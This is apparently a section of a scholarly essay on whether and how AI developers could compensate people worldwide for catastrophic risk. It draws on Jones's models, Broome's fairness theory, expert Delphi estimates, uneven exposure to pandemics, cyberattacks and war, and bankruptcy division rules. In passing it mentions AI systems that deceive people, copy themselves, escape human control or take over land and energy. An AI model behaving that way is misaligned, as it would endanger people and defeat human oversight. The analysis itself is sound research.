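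If the annual risk is 1%, society stops using AI when the value reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, the value rises slowly, so AI runs for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, AI runs for four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the stopping value is 5, and society should never start using AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

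His second model has a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or AI permanently speeds up growth. With γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1%. That is half the 14% that the formula in the previous section gives for v = 6, because Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. People who turned down the gamble would therefore become richer anyway.

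Longer lives change the results much more than money does. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life directly offset the risk of losing years, and they don't become less valuable as they add up, the way extra goods do. Developers could therefore compensate people with medicine for some risks that no cash payment would cover, if the medicine reached them.

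The models don't show that it would. They assume everyone has the same consumption, so the gains from AI automatically go to everyone. A risk below Jones's limits could be a good gamble for the average person and still leave the girl with the danger and none of the gains.

In the 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

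The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 to each. The March 2025 version seems to count spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which would make spending look about ten times more worthwhile than it is.

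The simple sum still gives a reason to consider prevention. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering a 1% risk to 0.99% is worth $1,000 to each person, far more than a $61 payment. If safety research could achieve that for less than the whole fund, spending the money on research would benefit the people exposed more than paying them would.

### Known deaths and unknown victims

In *Trying to value a life*, the philosopher John Broome (1978) argued that putting a price on the chance of death is a mistake. Suppose a project will certainly kill a particular person, who has nobody to leave money to. No finite sum would compensate him, because he couldn't use it. If the cost of a project is whatever would compensate the people who lose from it, the cost of his death is infinite.

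The economist E. J. Mishan avoided this result by pricing the risk before anyone knew who would die. Broome replied that this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. In one example, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. If the box is opened, no payment would satisfy the victims, so the government would reject the project. If it stays closed, everyone accepts a small sum for a small risk and the project goes ahead, although the same people die. Mishan's method would even favour a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person.

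Broome concluded that money is a poor measure of death, not that life is infinitely valuable or that every project that kills someone is wrong. He compared money with roses, since no number of roses could make up for a major loss, but this only shows that roses are a poor measure of large losses. Some projects that kill people are worth carrying out, but we can't establish this by checking whether everyone could be paid enough.

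His argument is strongest when somebody is certain to die. If a project has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the box contains either everyone's name or nobody's. Most likely it is empty, and then the people who took $100,000 gave up nothing. But sometimes a developer could open the box by doing more tests to find out whether a system is dangerous. If the company instead pays people before it has the results, it is buying their agreement cheaply because they don't yet know whether they are in danger.

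Broome's later lecture, *How to value a person's life* (2022), gives another reason not to measure harm by the compensation people demand. A 10% risk of death is twice as bad as a 5% risk, but people demand more than twice as much for it because they are less likely to be alive to spend the money. In the table above, exposing one person to a 10% risk costs $2.5 million, while exposing two people to 5% each costs $1.4 million, so a company could reduce its bill by spreading the same expected number of deaths over more people. Broome says that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board used this kind of valuation in 1982 and concluded that deaths from nuclear plants should be spread across the population instead of falling on the plants' neighbours. He agrees that spreading a risk can be fairer, but thinks the higher prices have nothing to do with fairness.

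### Why the measure pays rich people more

People with more money will pay more to avoid the same danger, so the value of a statistical life rises with income. If it rises in proportion to income, someone with a tenth of an American's income would receive $10,000 for a risk for which the American would receive $100,000. Economists use an estimate for poorer countries in which the value rises faster than income, which would reduce the poorer person's payment to about $3,200.

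In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing deaths from climate change in this way. In the agency's calculations, one Swiss life counts about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. A similar valuation in a 1995 report of the UN's climate panel caused a months-long dispute, because governments of poor countries took it to mean that an American was worth about 20 Indians.

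A defender can argue that $10,000 improves a poor person's life as much as $100,000 improves a rich person's, so both are fully compensated. But this relies on the "no worse off" reading of compensation, and Hayenhjelm objects that this reading makes it cheap to endanger poor people. The American government, by contrast, uses one value for all Americans, although rich Americans would pay more for safety than poor ones.

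The simplest remedy is to extend that practice to the whole world, as the climate panel recommended in 2001. If everyone receives the American amount, the total is $820 trillion. If everyone receives a world average, each person gets about $17,000 for a 1% risk, which is more than poor people would demand but much less than most Americans would. Broome warns that raising only the value of life can distort public spending, because a government might buy poor people more safety when they would rather have food or schools. A fund that pays cash avoids this problem because people can buy what they need.

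Broome prefers to value each healthy year of life equally. A 20-year-old with 60 healthy years ahead would then have six times the claim of a 70-year-old with ten. Differences between countries would be small, because the Swiss live only about 15% longer than Bangladeshis despite having 20 times the income. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt object that this is unfair to people who can expect short lives. Broome answers that the short lives themselves are unfair, and that richer countries should correct this by giving poorer ones more, not by changing the value of a year.

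Another option is to pay amounts with equal purchasing power. If prices in the girl's village are a third of American prices, $33,000 there buys as much as $100,000 in the United States. But the same goods matter more to someone who has little. Broome therefore suggests "value parity" exchange rates, which make a healthy year of life equally valuable in every country. He would use them to judge policies, so that a death in Bangladesh counts as much as one in Switzerland.

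If a fund used these rates to give everyone a payment of equal worth at value parity, poor people would still receive fewer dollars, because each dollar does more for them. A person with a tenth of the American's income would again receive $10,000 if the value of life is proportional to income. Anyone who thinks she should receive as much as the American needs a reason other than how much the money would improve her life.

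## Whether catastrophic AI risk falls on people unevenly

The calculations in the last section used the same 1% chance of death for everyone. That is reasonable if the catastrophe is extinction, but AI might also contribute to a pandemic, a long blackout, a war or a dictatorship, none of which would affect everyone equally.

People can differ in exposure, the probability that a given harm reaches them, and in vulnerability, how badly they fare if it does. In a pandemic, the girl in the Azerbaijani village may be less exposed than someone in the capital because she meets fewer strangers, but more vulnerable because the nearest hospital with oxygen is hours away. Her chance of dying is her chance of catching the disease multiplied by her chance of dying if she catches it. Most of the evidence consists of death counts, which reflect the product but don't show the two factors separately.

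### Extinction and age

Money and a remote home offer no protection from a catastrophe that kills everyone, but how much life each person would lose still depends on their age. In the United States, a ten-year-old can expect to live roughly 70 more years and an 80-year-old roughly nine. An immediate 1% risk of extinction therefore shortens the child's life expectancy by about eight months and the older person's by about one month.

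The gap is wider if the catastrophe is years away. An 80-year-old has a less than even chance of reaching 90, so she would probably die of something else before a catastrophe ten years from now. The child would then be 20, with about 60 years ahead of her. Differences in life expectancy between countries are small by comparison.

Extinction might also take years. If AI systems gradually took over land, energy and food supplies, people with savings and stockpiles would probably outlast people without them. The poor would then lose somewhat more life than the rich.

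### What 272 experts expected

For catastrophes short of extinction, we need some idea of which are likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy leaks to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

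For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks the panel judged most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems become able to do things such as deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident.

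| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong the experts might be as a group.

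Putting these percentages into the last section's formulas would be a mistake. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech, one of the groups behind the study, told the experts to base their answers on whichever type of harm was most severe. One panellist complained that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would already count as a catastrophe.

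A million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population. A 21.5% chance of a catastrophe that killed exactly that many would give the average person a risk of death of about 1 in 37,000, which is worth $270 if a life is valued at $10 million. The same chance of extinction would come to $2.15 million, if any sum were enough. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of around 800 million deaths and produced probability estimates for 2030 ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%.

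We also can't add the 24 percentages together because, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains, the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Another panellist asked whether "harm" meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. Compensation should be based on the difference, since AI developers don't owe anyone for cyberattacks that would have happened anyway.

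The experts also rated the vulnerability of seven groups in the AI economy and 14 industries on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and "affected stakeholders", the people AI affects indirectly, received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Developers typically received 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly received 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Hotels and restaurants scored lower, as did a combined sector of farming, mining, construction and manufacturing.

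None of these ratings distinguishes between countries or income groups, so the girl in Azerbaijan and a retired surgeon in Boston are both affected stakeholders. The study and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* both define exposure as the extent to which people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". By that definition, a villager who has never used AI is barely exposed, even though an engineered virus could kill her.

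Some panellists did write about poorer countries. One expected AI systems that work worse for some groups than for others to have the most severe effects in countries with limited digital infrastructure and among speakers of languages with little data. Another called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the north. These are individual comments from a panel that was badly placed to judge the matter. Of the 211 experts in the study's regional breakdown, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and two from Africa.

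### Engineered pandemics

AI could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen, and past pandemics give some idea of who would die. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* cites research that found the share of the population killed varied about 40-fold between countries. Influenza killed about 0.2% of the population in Denmark, 4.0% to 5.8% in Kenya, and up to 8% in one Indian province.

Part of that variation may come from the records. Deaths registered at the time suggest that influenza killed 0.47% to 0.88% of Japan's population, which would make Japan an exception in Asia. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) instead uses population counts for each prefecture and estimates that 3.62% to 3.71% died, at least four times as many. A fund that relied on registered deaths would have classed the Japanese among the safer populations.

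Danger also varies within countries. In *Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States*, Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell (2011) compared pneumonia death rates from before the 1918 influenza pandemic with those from 1918 to 1920. Cities with high rates before the pandemic tended to have high rates during it, with a rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that the cities kept the same order. Health authorities can therefore use pneumonia death rates from ordinary years to estimate roughly where a respiratory pandemic will be deadliest.

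The evidence from COVID-19 is more recent and less clear. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places could withstand global catastrophes. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, places whose governments tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while other places had 166.5 more.

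Richer countries generally coped better, but wealth explains only part of the difference. The United States fared badly despite having one of the highest scores on the Global Health Security Index, which measures how well countries are prepared for outbreaks. Jehn and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of political will and social cohesion. Islands did well even though they tend to score poorly on the index. Elsewhere, though, the index predicted excess deaths fairly well, and African countries stand out as vulnerable on it.

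An engineered pandemic would probably reach large, well-connected cities first, many of them rich, and later kill a larger share of people in places with weak health systems. But a designed pathogen could behave differently from influenza or COVID-19. It might kill children more often than old people, and if it started in several places at once, islands would have less time to close their borders. If it killed nearly everyone it infected, good hospitals would make little difference, and people in a remote village might be safer than people in a rich city.

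### Attacks on power grids and hospitals

So far, poor people seem to have the larger claim to compensation. Cyberattacks are the best counterexample, because rich countries run more of their essential services on software. According to Jehn and colleagues, older power grids are likely to be more resilient to large cyberattacks because operators can still run them by hand. Ukraine did this after Russian attacks disrupted the digital parts of its grid. If infrastructure collapsed across whole continents, farms that already use little fertiliser or pesticide should produce about as much food as they do now, while yields elsewhere would fall.

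The Delphi panel rated finance and information at the top and farming near the bottom, which fits this picture. In a long blackout, the first to die would include patients on ventilators and dialysis machines, who mostly live where such machines are available. People in large cities would be next, because they depend on constant deliveries of food, while people in the girl's village might hardly notice the first week.

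Over the following months, wealth would start to matter. Rich countries can pay for cyber defence, spare parts and stockpiles, and if food prices rise, they can outbid poor countries that also rely on imports. Poor people may also depend on digital systems they never use directly. One Delphi panellist mentioned the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and people separated from their families by conflict or migration.

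Digitisation raises a country's exposure to cyberattacks while wealth lowers its vulnerability, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger. No cyberattack has killed enough people for us to compare deaths across countries, as we can for the 1918 flu pandemic. Jehn and colleagues found that researchers rarely study large cyberattacks as a global risk.

### War and the places that might survive it

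AI might also make a major war more likely, for example by making weapons more powerful or by giving a government false warning of an attack. In a nuclear war, people in the countries under attack would die first. Jehn and colleagues rank the nine nuclear-armed states first among these countries, followed by their allies and countries in conflict with them. Many of these countries are rich.

Hunger could then kill people who were never targets. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight, and the far north would cool most. Frost could damage drinking-water pipes in most places north of 25°N. The Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states, and its oceans would keep temperatures steadier. According to work by Boyd and Wilson that the review summarises, Australia, New Zealand and Iceland have the best prospects among islands because they could feed their own populations. Vanuatu and the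 Solomon Islands grow more food than they need but have too little industry to maintain a modern economy without trade.

Trade could matter as much as climate. After Mount Tambora erupted in 1815 and dimmed the sun, Europe avoided famine only because it could import food from Russia. A war between the countries that export food and fuel could stop these shipments just when other countries needed them.

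The risk to a country like Azerbaijan is hard to quantify. It has no nuclear weapons and doesn't belong to NATO, but it borders Russia and Iran, which the review lists as in danger. It also lies at about 40° north, so the girl's village might escape the bombs and still lose its harvests and water supply to the cold.

A fund couldn't use the review to rank countries. The review counts how often the literature names each country as resilient or vulnerable, adds its own inferences, and describes the results as illustrative. Australia and New Zealand appear so often partly because a small group of researchers has concentrated on them. The same feature can also help in one disaster and hurt in another. A remote island can shut out a virus, but aid and spare parts take longer to reach it when its power grid fails.

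The review does not include AI among its hazards, and evidence about nuclear winter applies to AI only if AI causes something similar. Wind determines where soot spreads, whereas an AI system that had escaped human control, or a government that used one as a weapon, could choose its targets and respond to their defences. New Zealand's remoteness might then provide very little protection.

### Concentration of power

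A small group that controlled the most capable AI might take power without killing many people. Saeri and colleagues discuss an argument that AI would make this easier. Rulers now need people to work, administer the state and go along with its decisions, so people can pressure them by striking, boycotting or voting. If AI can replace those people, rulers no longer face that pressure.

People who have little to bargain with except their labour would lose first. In comments on jobs and inequality, one Delphi panellist rated clerical workers and people who find work through online platforms as very vulnerable, and cloud-computing companies as hardly vulnerable. Politically, citizens of democracies have more to lose than people who already live under a dictatorship. Foreigners never had a vote in the country that controls the AI, so they may have no way to resist even at the start.

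A fund could estimate lost wages, but the value of a statistical life doesn't measure the loss of political power. That loss is also unlikely to be compensated afterward, because people under an AI-backed dictatorship would have to seek compensation from the dictator, whereas survivors of a pandemic could hope for help from governments that still worked.

### Differences a fund could measure

A fund would have to know how likely each of these catastrophes is, and who would die in it, to set a different payment for each country. Many experts' estimates of the probabilities differ by a factor of ten or more. People in countries with weak health systems should have larger claims than Americans if pandemics are the main danger, but Americans may have larger claims if the main danger is nuclear war.

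How much this unevenness matters depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose that AI development adds a 5% chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, and no other danger. If the pandemic kills 0.2% of a country's population, as the 1918 one did in Denmark, each person there has a 0.01% risk of dying and a claim of $1,000, valuing a life at $10 million. If it kills 5%, roughly Kenya's rate, the risk is 0.25% and the claim is $25,000.

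Adding a 1% risk of extinction for everybody raises the two risks to 1.01% and 1.25%, and the claims to $101,000 and $125,000. The second person was owed 25 times as much as the first and is now owed only 24% more. At a 10% risk of extinction, the difference falls to about 2%. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it is still about 60%. People who think extinction is likely therefore have little reason to spend money working out which countries are most at risk, while people who worry mainly about pandemics have good reason to do so.

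Age differences don't shrink in this way, because the young would lose more years to extinction. Age is also easy to check wherever the state registers births, and life tables show how many more years people can expect to live at each age. Whether a fund should pay people according to how much they stand to lose is a separate moral question, but if it did, age is the difference it could measure best.

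Ordinary pneumonia death rates and measures of health care would probably be good enough to sort places into a few broad bands for a part of the fund that covers pandemics. They would not justify a separate rate for each country, because the records were so wrong about Japan.

The Delphi ratings are less useful for setting payments. A group rated 4 is not necessarily twice as vulnerable as a group rated 2. The experts also agreed mainly about the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated extremely vulnerable but on only 14% of those they rated moderately vulnerable, and a payment scale would have to be accurate for the moderate cases too.

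Income is easier to measure than resilience, so a fund could use low income as a proxy for danger. This would work reasonably well for pandemics, but for cyberattacks and nuclear war it might send the larger payments to the people in less danger. A fund that wants to favour the poor therefore needs a reason other than their exposure to AI risk.

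## Equal shares or shares in proportion to exposure

A fund that could pay everyone in full would pay more to people in greater danger. But the sample windfall payment of $61 covers only about six cents of every $100 owed, so whoever runs the fund has to decide how much less than the full amount each person gets.

Economists call this a claims problem. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, describes it as a fund and a group of claimants whose claims add up to at least as much as the fund holds. A division rule must pay out the whole fund without giving anyone more than her claim or making anyone pay in. Many rules meet these conditions, and their results differ widely.

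### Four rules for dividing too little money

Suppose three people have claims of 100, 200 and 300 because they face different risks of dying in a pandemic that AI helps to cause. The fund holds 200.

The equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than her claim. Here each person gets 66.7. If the fund held 400, the person with the smallest claim would get her full 100 and the other two would get 150 each.

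The proportional rule pays each claimant the same fraction of her claim. The fund covers a third of the total claimed, so the payments are 33.3, 66.7 and 100.

The equal losses rule subtracts the same amount from every claim, except that no one's payment can fall below zero. The claims exceed the fund by 400, or 133.3 per person, which is more than the smallest claim. The person with that claim therefore gets nothing, and the other two lose 150 each, which leaves them with 50 and 150.

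The Talmud, the ancient compilation of Jewish law and commentary, contains a fourth answer, in which a dead man's creditors have exactly these claims and receive 50, 75 and 75. Scholars struggled with the numbers for centuries, and one suspected a copying error. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) explains them with another Talmudic case, in which two people hold a garment. The first claims all of it and the second claims half. The second person concedes the other half, so they split only the disputed half equally. The first gets three quarters of the garment and the second gets one quarter.

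Aumann and Maschler prove that for any set of claims, exactly one division treats every pair of claimants in this way. In the example, the people with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The first person claims only 100 of this, so the other 25 goes to the second person, and they split the remaining 100 equally. The people with claims of 200 and 300 receive 150 between them. Each claims all of it, so they get 75 each.

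Put more simply, the rule gives everyone an equal share of each extra dollar as the fund grows, until the person with the smallest claim has received half of what she is owed. She then receives nothing more until the others have received half of theirs. Once everyone has half, the rule divides losses the way it previously divided payments. Aumann and Maschler suggest a psychological reason for the change at the halfway point. People who get back less than half of a debt tend to write it off and care about what they receive, while people who get more than half care about what is still missing.

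A fund that pays $61 per head would be far below half of the total claims. As long as every claim is above $122, the Talmudic rule divides such a fund equally, just as the equal awards rule does. Someone in three times as much danger as her neighbour would get nothing extra. Aumann and Maschler defend dividing a very small estate equally by arguing that the part of a debt that exceeds the entire estate may be irrelevant, since nobody can get more than the whole estate. This argument is less convincing for risk, because how badly a company endangered someone doesn't depend on how much money it later set aside.

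### Adding a danger that everyone shares

All three people also face a risk of extinction. Suppose this adds 1,000 to each claim, while the fund still holds 200.

| Rule | Claims of 100, 200 and 300 | Claims of 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 |
| Proportional | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 61.1, 66.7, 72.2 |
| Equal losses | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 50, 150 |
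| Talmudic | 50, 75, 75 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 |

Under the proportional rule, the largest payment was three times the smallest but is now only 18% larger, and under the Talmudic rule all payments are now equal. The more of the danger is shared, the less it matters whether the fund uses the proportional rule, the Talmudic rule or equal shares.

The equal losses rule is an exception. If everyone is owed 1,000 more, everyone's loss also rises by 1,000, so the payments don't change. They would become more alike only if the fund grew too. With 1,200 to divide, the payments would be 300, 400 and 500.

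In the last section, people in the safer country had claims of $101,000 each and people in the other had claims of $125,000. Suppose the countries have equal populations and the fund has $61 per head. The equal awards rule pays everybody $61. The proportional rule pays each person $54.50 in the safer country and $67.50 in the other. The equal losses rule pays nothing in the safer country and $122 per person in the other.

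Equal losses would be hard to explain to a person in the safer country, who faces a 1% risk of death but gets nothing because people elsewhere face 1.25%. When the fund is small, a slightly wrong estimate can also decide whether a whole country is paid. The rule could be defended as giving priority to the people with the largest uncompensated loss, but these problems leave equality and proportion as the serious candidates.

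### The case for proportion

Modern bankruptcy law often divides an estate in proportion to the debts. The rationale, as Aumann and Maschler put it, is that "one looks at dollars rather than people". Applying this rule to AI would mean paying the same amount for each unit of risk, whoever bears it.

The best-known philosophical argument for proportional shares is John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome says a person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is a duty owed to them, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates this with Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. He has promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong and he should repay half of each debt, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio.

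For Broome, fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Romeo would be just as fair if he paid 5 and 15, or nothing at all. But Broome also has a separate requirement that claims should be satisfied, as Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly*, so Romeo may not simply default. A company that paid nobody for AI risk would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense but would still fail to pay what it owed. Wintein and Heilmann prefer to count that failure as unfairness too.

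They also distinguish two kinds of claim, which affects how to think about the $61. Abram's claim is absolute, because Romeo owes him the full 20 no matter what Romeo owes anyone else. The other kind is a notional claim. In their example, Anna spent one day a week on a joint project and Beta spent three, and the project is worth 20 when they separate. Each has a claim on the whole value, but Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna gets 5 and Beta gets 15. Anna can't complain that she is 15 short, because 5 was her fair share.

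If the girl in Azerbaijan is owed compensation for a 1% risk of death, the amount doesn't depend on the size of the fund, and $61 is a small fraction of it. But under Bostrom and colleagues' argument for sharing the gains, she is more like Anna, with her life as her stake. On this reading, $61 could be all she is owed, provided the fund contained all the gains the developers ought to share. Both readings support paying people in proportion to their exposure, but only the first implies that the fund is too small.

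Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, argue that a general principle of fairness does not imply the proportional rule. Broome's own formula can't be applied until somebody decides what people have a claim to. Piller gives the example of distributing scarce life-saving treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim than the old, but age makes no difference if the claim is to treatment when they are ill.

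The same question arises for AI risk. If the girl is owed compensation for the life she stands to lose, her claim grows with her exposure. If she is owed redress because companies risked her life without asking her, her claim may be the same as everyone else's, and satisfying those claims equally would mean paying everyone the same amount.

### The case for equality

The idea that everyone suffered the same wrong needs some defence. In the earlier case of Smith and his pistol, pulling the trigger seems worse if he thinks the gun is probably loaded than if he thinks it probably isn't. So a wrong that consists in disregarding someone's life also seems to grow with the risk.

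A supporter of equal shares can reply that AI developers made the same decision about everybody. They did not choose to expose people in one country to a deadlier pandemic than people in another, and could hardly have predicted which country would suffer more. But if a company tested a dangerous system in a poor country because nobody there could sue, it would show those people less respect than it showed others, and would owe them more.

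The practical arguments for equality are stronger. Paying in proportion to exposure requires knowing how much danger each person faces, and the available records can be as inaccurate as Japan's records of the 1918 influenza. With the last section's 5% risk of a pandemic and 1% risk of extinction, an error like that would lower a claim by only about 12%, but accurate measurements would also make less difference.

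Measuring danger also costs money. In the two-country example, the proportional rule pays people in the more dangerous country $6.50 more than equal division does. If measuring danger costs over $6 per person, even they end up with less than $61. This is a good argument against assessing people one by one, but not against sorting countries into a few bands, which costs almost nothing per person.

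Bands would still give governments something to fight over. A country of 100 million people would gain $1.3 billion by moving from the safer band to the more exposed one, so it would have good reason to hire experts who could make its hospitals look worse. People would also have to argue publicly that their lives had been in more danger than other people's. Governments fought for months over the valuation of lives in the 1995 climate report, even though that report didn't distribute any money. Equal payments would leave only the question of whether each person qualifies.

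### Whether equal payment ignores unequal losses

Critics can object that equal shares ignore differences in how much people lose. In the example without extinction, payments of 66.7 cover two thirds of the smallest claim but only 22% of the largest, so the person with the largest claim, 300, has reason to complain.

Her complaint weakens once everyone also has a claim of 1,000 for extinction. The same payments then cover 6.1% of the smallest claim and 5.1% of the largest. The fund runs out after paying each of the three claimants a small part of that 1,000, long before it reaches the amounts by which their claims differ.

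There is a reason to pay for the common part of the risk first, even if, as critics could argue, an extra unit of risk is just as bad whether it comes from a virus or from extinction. The fund has to pay for extinction risk beforehand, but it can compensate survivors of a pandemic, blackout or war afterwards, and these survivable disasters are the ones that threaten people unequally. A fund could therefore make equal payments in advance and keep money back for actual victims, without having to predict who they will be. The later payments would not reach victims who die without heirs, or anyone at all if the catastrophe destroys the fund.

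Age is harder to deal with this way, because young people would lose more from extinction itself. If a ten-year-old and an 80-year-old each receive a single payment of $61, the child gets much less for each month of expected life she loses because of the risk.

Paying everyone the same amount every year would solve most of this problem without setting a different rate for each age. The child can expect about 70 payments and the 80-year-old about nine, which is nearly the ratio of their losses. But the child would wait a long time for most of the money, and both would depend on the fund surviving.

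### A neighbour with a shelter

So far the differences have been in the risk of death, which combines exposure with vulnerability. To separate the two, suppose that two neighbours each face a 1% chance that an engineered virus reaches their town. If it does, anyone without protection has a 50% chance of dying. One neighbour spends $20,000 on a shelter with filtered air and a year's food, which reduces her chance of dying to 10%. The other can't afford one.

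Their exposure is the same, but he has a 0.5% risk of death and she has a 0.1% risk. If we value both lives at $10 million, his risk is a loss of $50,000 and hers is a loss of $10,000. She has also spent $20,000 that she would have kept if nobody had created the danger, so her total loss is $30,000.

His claim to compensation is therefore $20,000 larger. Being unable to buy a shelter would not have harmed him if the developers had not created the danger, so it is no defense that they didn't make him poor. They endangered him as he actually was, without a shelter, and he lost more as a result.

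Now suppose the danger is extinction and no shelter helps. The neighbours face the same risk of death and would lose the same thing. The poor neighbour's need may still be a good reason to give him more money, but it would be just as good a reason if AI were perfectly safe. His claim of need is therefore separate from his claim to compensation.

Paying people more for being vulnerable can discourage them from protecting themselves. If a well-funded compensation fund pays in full for each person's remaining risk, the richer neighbour gets $50,000 without the shelter. Building it gives her $40,000 worth of safety but reduces her compensation by the same amount, so she is worse off by the $20,000 she spent on it. With no fund, she would have built the shelter.

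The importance of this incentive depends on how much of each claim the fund pays. If the fund paid less than half, she would still build this shelter, since she would lose less than $20,000 of compensation. At six cents per $100, she would lose $24. The incentive therefore matters little if the fund is poor, but it is a serious concern if the fund could pay most of what people are owed.

Reimbursing the cost of the shelter would not give her a reason to get one, because the fund would pay her $50,000 without it or $30,000 with it, and either would leave her fully compensated. Paying by exposure works better. If the fund gives both neighbours $50,000, the amount for an unprotected person, she keeps the benefit of her precautions and he can afford a shelter of his own. She receives $20,000 more than full compensation, which is a cost of giving her the incentive.

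Governments face the same incentive. If a country's share depends on its death rate from pneumonia, building hospitals reduces its share. The fund could avoid this by using death rates from before the fund was announced. Countries that had already spent heavily on health would still get less than those that hadn't, but no country could get more by cutting its health spending now.

### When need makes a claim stronger

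A need doesn't always give someone a claim. Piller's example is a person who needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour he has helped before may owe him an onion, but very few others do. Likewise, a poor villager's need for money does not by itself show that an AI company must provide it.

Wintein and Heilmann suggest that need can also make an existing claim on a fund stronger without making it larger. In one of their cases, Romeo owes Abram 20, Benvolio 60 and Capulet 40, but has only 80 left. Abram needs his money twice as much as the others need theirs. If Romeo doubled the weight of Abram's claim and divided the money in proportion to the weighted claims, Abram would get 22.86, which is more than Romeo owes him. They would instead pay Abram 20 and divide the rest in proportion to the other two claims, giving Benvolio 36 and Capulet 24.

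Capping each payment at the amount owed sometimes forces a departure from Broome's formula. Wintein and Heilmann (2024) show in *How to be absolutely fair Part II* that no rule can always pay out the whole fund, give no one more than she is owed, and satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. For instance, if Romeo has enough to repay everyone, he should do so, even though some claims are stronger than others and this satisfies them all equally.

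Suppose the person with the claim of 100 in the worked example is poor, and her need doubles the strength of her claim. The payments change from 33.3, 66.7 and 100 to 57.1, 57.1 and 85.7. If her need made the claim six times as strong, she would reach the cap of 100, and the others would get 40 and 60. Beyond that point, greater need can't increase her compensation. Any further help would have to be justified by a duty to relieve poverty.

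With $61 per head and claims of around $100,000, nobody would come close to the cap, so a fund could favour poor people quite strongly and still describe every payment as compensation. But it would have to justify taking need into account. In one of Wintein and Heilmann's cases, need counts because Romeo is "bound to care for the needs" of the people he owes. A government has such a duty to its citizens. A company that endangered strangers clearly owes them for the danger, but it is less clear that it must also look after their other needs.

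Weighting claims by need might lead back to equal payments. If we value lives in proportion to income, someone with a tenth of an American's income has a tenth of the claim. If each dollar also matters ten times as much to her, and we multiply her claim by ten to reflect that, both people get the same amount. If we instead value both lives equally and then add a weight for need, the poorer person gets more.

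### A floor for everyone and a supplement for some

A fund could combine equality and proportion, since many people will find something right in both. It might pay each of the three people in the original example a floor of 40 and divide the remaining 80 in proportion to what each still has to come, which is 60, 160 and 260. The payments would be 50, 66.7 and 83.3. A higher floor would bring the payments closer to equality and a lower one closer to proportion, but the example gives no reason to choose 40.

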